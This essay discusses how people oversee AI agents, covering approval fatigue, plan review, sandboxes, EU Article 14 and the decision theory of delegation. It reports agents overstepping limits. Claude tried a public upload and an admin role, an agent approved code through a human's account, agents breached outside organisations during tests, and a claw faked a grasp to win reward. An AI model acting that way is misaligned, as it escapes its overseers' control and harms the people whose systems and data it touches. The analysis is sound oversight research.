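The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many and nearly all are harmless. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect.

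But even early in a session, the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue cannot be the main reason they did so badly. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to files that weren't theirs. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the test was about, so some may have assumed that nothing in it could do harm.

A programmer working on the hospital's website has more to lose and knows which database holds the real appointments, so he would probably check more carefully before approving a command to delete it. But he may also have a deadline and several agents running at once. The 13.6% therefore shows how badly approval can fail, but it is a poor estimate of how often programmers miss dangerous commands in their own work.

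### What programmers say about prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee complained that stopping to approve requests defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

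About three-quarters of the participants said they looked more closely at requests to change files, delete them or gain extra privileges. If they did, they should do better than Anthropic's testers on dangerous commands. However, people often misjudge their own vigilance, and volunteers for a study about permissions may care more about permissions than most programmers do.

Reading an approval prompt doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not included enough information for the user to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

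Programmers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions more carefully, either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant. People who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than people who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

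Approving a familiar, safe action without close review can be sensible. It is harder to defend when the agent wants to read secrets or other sensitive files, but 21% of respondents said they often did so. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, careless and possibly fake ones.

### Can a plan show what will go wrong?

The gap between 3% and 39% is some evidence that people control agents better through plans than through commands. A plan explains in ordinary language what the agent is trying to do, and changing it early saves the programmer from fixing a finished mistake. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products, finds that prompts for single commands give people the least information, often just the raw command on one line, so people may do better with plans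 largely because plans are easier to read.

Plans also reveal purposes that may not be clear from individual commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. An agent working on the hospital's website could copy a list of patients into a temporary folder and, twenty commands later, upload the folder to an outside service. Either command could look harmless to someone who had forgotten the other.

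However, people can reject a plan without having noticed any danger in it. The programmer who sent back the cancellation plan wanted to add the waiting list, and nothing in the original plan would have hurt anyone. People can also reject a plan because they prefer a different method or because the agent has proposed too much work. Sending back a plan usually takes a sentence and produces a better one, while refusing a command may just hold up the work. We would therefore expect people to reject plans much more often than commands even if they were equally alert to danger in both.

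Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so its experiment cannot show whether people check plans better than commands. To find out, someone would have to hide the same harmful step in a plan for one group and in a permission prompt for another. People reading the plan might well notice the step more often, but they might also skim a long plan after approving ten good ones.

Even a programmer who reads plans perfectly will miss harm that isn't in them. Anthropic describes two cases from its own offices. In one, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The automated check stopped both. A programmer would have been right to approve a plan to "upload the report"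 or "set up read-only billing access", because the danger was in how Claude tried to carry it out.

Approving the plan gives the programmer actual control over the details only if the agent keeps to it and the plan covers everything that matters. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work, but some of the same people described agents that went off on tangents or forgot earlier decisions. Several also felt they had little control over how an agent worked, despite the effort they put into planning.

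### When refusing a command changes nothing

Refusing a command can have less effect than the programmer expects. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. People often want an agent to find another way, for instance when it can finish a task without reading a confidential file. But someone who refuses to let it open a password file may not want it to use the password at all.

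Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let people say whether they are refusing one action or ruling out an approach. A programmer who objects to a command could then change the plan.

An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project, and it changed others as well. If the user had been approving each file change, they could have stopped this, provided they noticed that the files belonged to the wrong project.

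Reviewing the finished change might catch an unwanted edit of that kind, but the review can become a formality. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up that required someone other than the author to approve changes to its main code. Of the 263 changes merged under this rule, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The company's records could therefore show human approval for a change that no human had reviewed.

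### Evidence from the company selling the alternative

Anthropic released its August figures to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the automated check. The check became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August, and in October Anthropic said it would soon extend this to most Claude apps. The company benefits if people let its agent run longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

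Anthropic designed the test, chose what counted as dangerous and built the check that performed better, though this does not make the figures wrong. It also reported that, among real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the check. But users chose which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

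In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval doesn't keep people safe. He points out that the check missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to live systems.

The independent surveys support Anthropic's claim that programmers often approve actions without reading them closely, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions are approved. They also don't show whether people using other products reject plans more often than commands. Rejection rates for Codex or GitHub Copilot would help, particularly if actions were explained differently in their prompts.

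### Plain descriptions and rules set in advance

One independent experiment suggests that people can do much better when prompts are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, including 7 that went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

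People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, although the two studies differ in almost every respect. Most of the overreach they allowed was mild. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, which they hadn't asked for but may have found helpful.

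In a second group, an automated review approved eight harmless actions, leaving people with 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so having fewer prompts did not make them noticeably stricter. Removing eight prompts may be too small a change to matter, especially since a programmer can see hundreds in a day.

The third group set rules before the assistant started. They chose whether the assistant could always go ahead, had to ask first, or was never allowed to act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. These rules fall between approving a plan and approving each command, since one decision covers many actions. They seem a sensible way to keep control without constant interruptions.

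Yet this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who had to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was working. When it asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Perhaps setting the rules made people think they had already dealt with the risks. The groups may also have differed, because Yan recruited some participants for this group alone after random assignment had ended.

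People in all three groups reported high control, and those who had set rules did not differ reliably from the others. The rule-setters let the assistant carry out 148 of its 245 unrequested actions, including 133 that they personally approved.

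## How much detail people must control when AI acts for them

Like many programmers, Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, had trouble with permission prompts. When he tested Claude Code, he often didn't understand the actions he had to approve or the reasons for them, and he soon gave it blanket permission to run many common commands. He argues in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that people can still control agents, because approving every step is only one way to supervise them.

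Lee wants people to make the strategic decisions and leave routine work to agents. Each agent would have access only to what its task requires, a rule security engineers call the *principle of least privilege*. Companies struggle to apply this rule strictly to employees, who do many different jobs in a week. But a company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task and run it in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that usually contains no real customer data. If the result is poor, someone deletes the copy and tries again.

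People would then review the agent's proposal before anyone acted on it. Many software companies already test new code, have an experienced developer read it and release it to a small share of users first. Lee thinks the same approach works for physical projects. An agent might one day design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months, so a week of review would add little to the total time. However capable the agent was, the chief executive might also realise, on seeing the blueprint, that she had forgotten to mention something important.

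### Whether competition will push people out

Lee was responding to a warning from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, they argue that companies, governments and armies might have to cut back on expensive human checks of AI decisions or lose to rivals that do. People would then be handing influence to AI systems, which would not need to scheme for it.

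Lee replies that banks and hospitals could already work much faster with less oversight, but they keep it because a serious mistake would harm them more than the extra speed would help. This is a good argument where regulators are watching and the organisation bears the consequences of its own mistakes. It is weaker for a video game start-up, which Lee accepts might skip formal code review, and for decisions that take effect immediately, such as financial trades.

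The two sides partly agree on policy. Bengio and colleagues want governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and restrict their autonomy in important social roles. If every competitor has to keep human checks, none loses business by doing so. Lee also counts regulation among the reasons organisations will stay cautious. They disagree mainly about whether rules and liability will be strong enough to keep human checks in place when checking becomes expensive compared with the work itself.

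They also disagree about how capable agents will become. A reader commenting below Lee's article objects that a sandbox only contains an agent that cannot hack its way out, and that human approval only helps if the agent cannot persuade people to approve bad plans. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so his case is strongest for agents that people can still contain and understand.

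### Agents that stay within the task

In addition to external limits on an agent's access, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo would build limits into its motives, an approach they call *supervised delegation*. The agent would decide for itself how to do a task but have no lasting goals outside the tasks people gave it. It would work out the limits of a task from the context as well as the wording of its instructions, as a competent employee does.

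Such an agent would not ignore an instruction based on what it thought the person really wanted, or do useful things that nobody had requested. The woman who asks it to book a hospital appointment might be pleased if it also cancelled her lunch to make room, but it should leave the lunch alone or ask her. Tallinn and Ngo accept the loss of usefulness in such cases because they want a clear boundary between delegation and full autonomy.

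Tallinn and Ngo expect people to keep supervising an agent after it is in use. Users would report when it misunderstood them or acted without instructions, and developers would use those reports in training. Judging whether an action was part of the task is easier than predicting its long-term effects, but people can misjudge even simple tasks. In one experiment, people rewarded a robotic claw for grasping a ball, and the claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Tallinn and Ngo think people will eventually need other AI systems to help them supervise, so they will also have to find ways to check those systems.

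*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, proposes that an AI system should have to ask a person before taking any consequential action, such as firing someone or making a large payment. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK", so the system might need to teach them the background and even quiz them.

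This requirement would deal with people who approve requests without reading them, but it would take far too long for routine commands. The speaker expects strong pressure to drop it because it would slow everything down, but worries more that regulators would use it to stop AI from doing work it could do well. The speaker compares this to the New York subway, which, according to the speaker, still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Requiring an approver could likewise preserve a job without making anyone safer.

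### Keeping authority but losing influence

All these proposals assume that people who make the high-level decisions will still determine what happens. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could keep the formal power to decide while losing most of their real influence. On their account, this could happen even if no agent disobeys or seeks power.

For example, elected politicians might still vote on every law but find it hard to disagree with the AI systems that advised them on which laws to pass, drafted those laws and explained existing law. Oversight boards might still meet but struggle to control the systems that carried out policy. If the boards needed AI to review those systems, they would depend on the same technology they were supposed to check.

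This challenges the idea that people can safely choose the goal and delegate the plan. When people learn about their options from an agent, its descriptions may change which goal they choose. The woman might decide against surgery because her agent told her the waiting list was a year long. She would have made the decision herself, but whether it was a good decision would depend on the agent being right about the wait.

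Kulveit and colleagues think the wider danger comes from people becoming unnecessary. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens influence between elections. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to one that lives off oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its people. They also argue that trouble in one area can spread to others. For example, if displaced workers depended on state payments, the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their taxes.

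The argument describes how people could lose influence, but it does not show that they will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as this one assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might have time to notice the problem and change their institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. These would be more informative than counting the decisions that a person still signs.

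### Control without a hand on every detail

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) define control in a way that does not depend on who performs each action. They developed the definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* for the debate about weapons that select their own targets. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are morally responsible for their actions, and proposed two conditions.

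The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who wants a self-driving car to get him home in time for a football match. He also wants to arrive safely, so the car should not take sharp turns at high speed. It should also obey traffic laws, even if he doesn't mind breaking them. The car can meet this condition without the passenger choosing any of the turns.

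Good results do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an agent may book ten appointments honestly just because slots were available each time. Testing whether the agent responds to the woman's objection to lying requires a case where lying would get her an earlier slot.

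The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Neither the programmers nor the commander has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so the weapon is not under meaningful control.

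Kozlovski uses Uber's fatal crash in Tempe to argue that a company cannot meet the condition by arbitrarily designating the safety driver as the responsible person. That person needs suitable training and a system that makes it possible to act on the responsibility.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that this kind of control depends mainly on how well the system's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons, and less on whether they physically operate it. Some critics of autonomous weapons disagree and insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think careful planning could sometimes be enough, but they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. They also warn that a person who just presses a button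 whenever a light comes on is present but not in control. Programmers do something similar when they approve commands by default.

But the definition of meaningful human control doesn't specify how much control the user has. The reasons a system responds to can be those of designers or lawmakers, so a train can meet the definition even if its passengers control almost nothing about it. The passengers may be satisfied with that, but someone whose agent is negotiating with her employer would probably want it to respond to her reasons, not only to those of the company that built it.

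Kozlovski adds that more than one action can fit a person's reasons. Suppose the agent finds a slot on Tuesday at a distant hospital and another on Friday near the woman's home. If neither is clearly better, the agent can book either one and still be responding to her reasons. But she may want to choose, and the agent cannot work out the right answer for her, so it has good reason to ask even when nothing dangerous is at stake.

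### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk AI systems. INNOQ's *Article 14*, an unofficial copy of the law, gives the basic rule that people must be able to oversee such systems effectively while they are in use. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

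According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not be enough to resist the bias, since the programmers who knew about agents' security problems were more likely to approve actions without close review. The ability to override also helps little if someone can no longer do the task, as pilots' loss of manual skill shows.

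Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output of most high-risk systems. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it. This makes sense if a false match could get an innocent person arrested, and two people might catch more mistakes than one. But the second check will add little if both people trust the machine too much.

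Article 14 is more specific than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions about what overseers can do. It requires a way to stop the system, which neither tracking nor tracing requires. The duty to make a system understandable to its overseers resembles the first half of tracing. But an overseer can understand a system and be able to stop it even if the system doesn't respond to the right reasons. In an example Kozlovski discusses, a hiring manager rejects an applicant on the recommendation of an accredited program that is biased against Black women. The manager could overrule the program, but only if he had some reason to suspect the bias.

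These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. An ordinary agent that books appointments or writes code would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect most people who delegate everyday tasks.

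### When delegation is worth the risk

The law specifies what people must be able to do once a system is in use, but someone first has to decide whether to use it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a choice under uncertainty that depends on the *accuracy* of the agent's beliefs, the *alignment* of its values with the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the range of actions and problems available to it.

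They show that a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision only under very strict conditions. If the agent shares her values, she must *totally trust* its beliefs: whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she must expect at least that amount too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. If she learned the agent's beliefs and values and then preferred one action to another, the agent would have to prefer it too. Hardly any person or machine is likely to meet that standard.

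Delegating a limited set of decisions is much easier to justify than delegating all of them. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will have to decide whether to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She knows an overly cautious forecaster who says 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. If he decides for her and the ticket costs 50 cents, he will buy it only when it is going to rain. If it costs 90 cents, he will never buy it, although she would want him to if she knew he had said 60%. Still, whatever the price, he does at least as well on average as she would by relying on her own guess. She can therefore let him decide about the ticket without trusting him with everything.

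For cases where the person doesn't know which decisions will come up, Herrmann and colleagues give each decision-maker a score. They imagine a series of gambles that someone can accept or reject. The loss, *L*, is the average cost of accepting bad gambles and rejecting good ones. The gain, *G*, is the average winnings from accepting good ones. The score is

*S* = *L* − *G*

and a lower score is better. A person should delegate if

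*S*(agent, on the problems the agent would face) ≤ *S*(person, on the problems she would face)

The person and the agent can face different problems because the agent may have options that the person lacks. In one example, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob can open the same three and two more that always give a reward. They have the same beliefs and values. Alice scores 2.56 − 2.67 = −0.11, and Bob scores 1.53 − 3.10 = −1.57. Bob's lower score favors delegation, so Alice should delegate to him even though he is no better than she is at deciding which boxes to open.

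Reach can also make delegation worse, because some of the options it adds may be very harmful. A programmer's agent can do more with full access to the hospital's database than with a copy, but it can also delete the real appointments. By limiting access, Lee gives up some of the benefits of reach to avoid such losses.

The condition is clear, but it depends on numbers that nobody can simply look up. It also assumes that both the person and the agent have consistent beliefs and preferences, which Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true in practice, particularly of AI based on neural networks. Finally, it compares deciding alone with handing the decision over, while most people who use agents do something in between, letting the agent act but checking some of what it does.

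### What one check is worth

A simple rule can show when it pays to check. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss > cost of the review

Suppose an agent's command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The expected loss is $10, so a reviewer who caught every harmful command would save $10 per review on average. One who caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did overall, would save $1.36. One who caught 5%, like the testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts, would save $0.50.

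If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, the first of those testers could spend about 82 seconds on each command before the review cost more than it saved, and the second could spend 30 seconds. Human review would be worth much less alongside an automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 6 of the 1,053 planted commands that the automated check missed. With the other numbers unchanged, adding a person to the automated check would save about 6 cents per command, enough to pay for roughly three seconds of the reviewer's time.

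Despite these figures, reviewing agents' work can still be worthwhile. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions, of which one, on average, will cause a $10,000 loss. If only 10 of the actions could cause that loss, because nobody can undo them, each of the 10 has a 1 in 10 chance of doing so. Even if reviewers catch only 13.6% of harmful actions, reviewing one of these 10 prevents an average loss of $136. Reviewing only those 10 would prevent as much harm as reviewing all 1,000, with a hundredth of the effort, and would leave time to read each one properly.

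It is hard to know which 10 they are. Payments and deletions are easy to recognise, but a script that looks routine can contain a harmful step. The agent may also decide which actions to show. A sensible rule would therefore base review partly on what an action could affect, such as real patient records, and not only on how dangerous the agent says the action is.

The formula also helps explain the dispute about competition. Suppose a company would pay only $1,000 of the $10,000 loss, and its customers would bear the rest. A review worth $1.36 to everyone together is then worth less than 14 cents to the company. If the review costs 50 cents, the company saves money by skipping it, even though doing the review would leave everyone together better off. Bengio and colleagues' warning is most convincing in cases like this, while Lee's reply is strongest when the company has to pay the full loss.

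Average losses are a poor guide when a single mistake could kill someone or destroy a company, because the money saved on a thousand quick approvals can't make up for a death. A hospital may reasonably insist on review in such cases even if review costs slightly more than it saves on average, especially since the chance of harm is usually a guess.

### Why an agent is not a train

A train cannot leave its track, so a passenger who knows her destination and the timetable knows almost everything about how she will get there. When the woman asks an AI agent for the earliest appointment, her request determines much less about what will happen, because the agent chooses how to get it. If the agent exaggerates her symptoms to get it, it has made a moral choice that she may never learn about.

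A robotaxi is somewhere in between, since it chooses lanes and gaps in traffic but has to stay on the road. Designers can restrict it further. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control if it had its own lane. A sandbox similarly restricts a coding agent. People can leave more of the details to the machine when such restrictions rule out the most dangerous choices.

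However, limiting what an agent can access does not control how it uses that access. The woman's agent needs to contact the hospital to book an appointment, and the same access lets it lie to the hospital. If she blocked its messages, it couldn't book the appointment. She has to rely on its motives, read the message before it goes out, or both. Reading one message takes much less effort than approving every web search that led to it.

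Limits can also fail. In July 2026, according to the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

These incidents count against Lee's claim that controlling agents doesn't seem very hard, because the companies involved were among those that understood the technology best. They do not refute his case for restricting access, since people can correct misconfigured tests, and the agents would have had even more freedom without any restrictions. The reader who commented on his article doubted that better restrictions would hold against more capable agents, and that question is harder to settle.

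For Tallinn and Ngo, the incidents show how far current agents are from reliably staying within a task. They provide less evidence about Bengio and colleagues' prediction, since a test can go wrong without competitive pressure. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a leading company will sometimes slow down after a public failure, but it was too short to show what the company would do if caution meant losing its lead. The incidents have little effect on Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They worry that people could lose influence even if every agent stayed within its limits, so preventing break-ins would not resolve their concern.

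The incidents also affect whether to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues' condition for delegating depends on the problems the agent will actually face, and an agent that gets past its limits can reach systems that nobody included in the estimate. A company that relies on a sandbox to justify fewer approvals therefore needs people to try to break out of it before the agent starts work, and again whenever the company switches to a more capable model.
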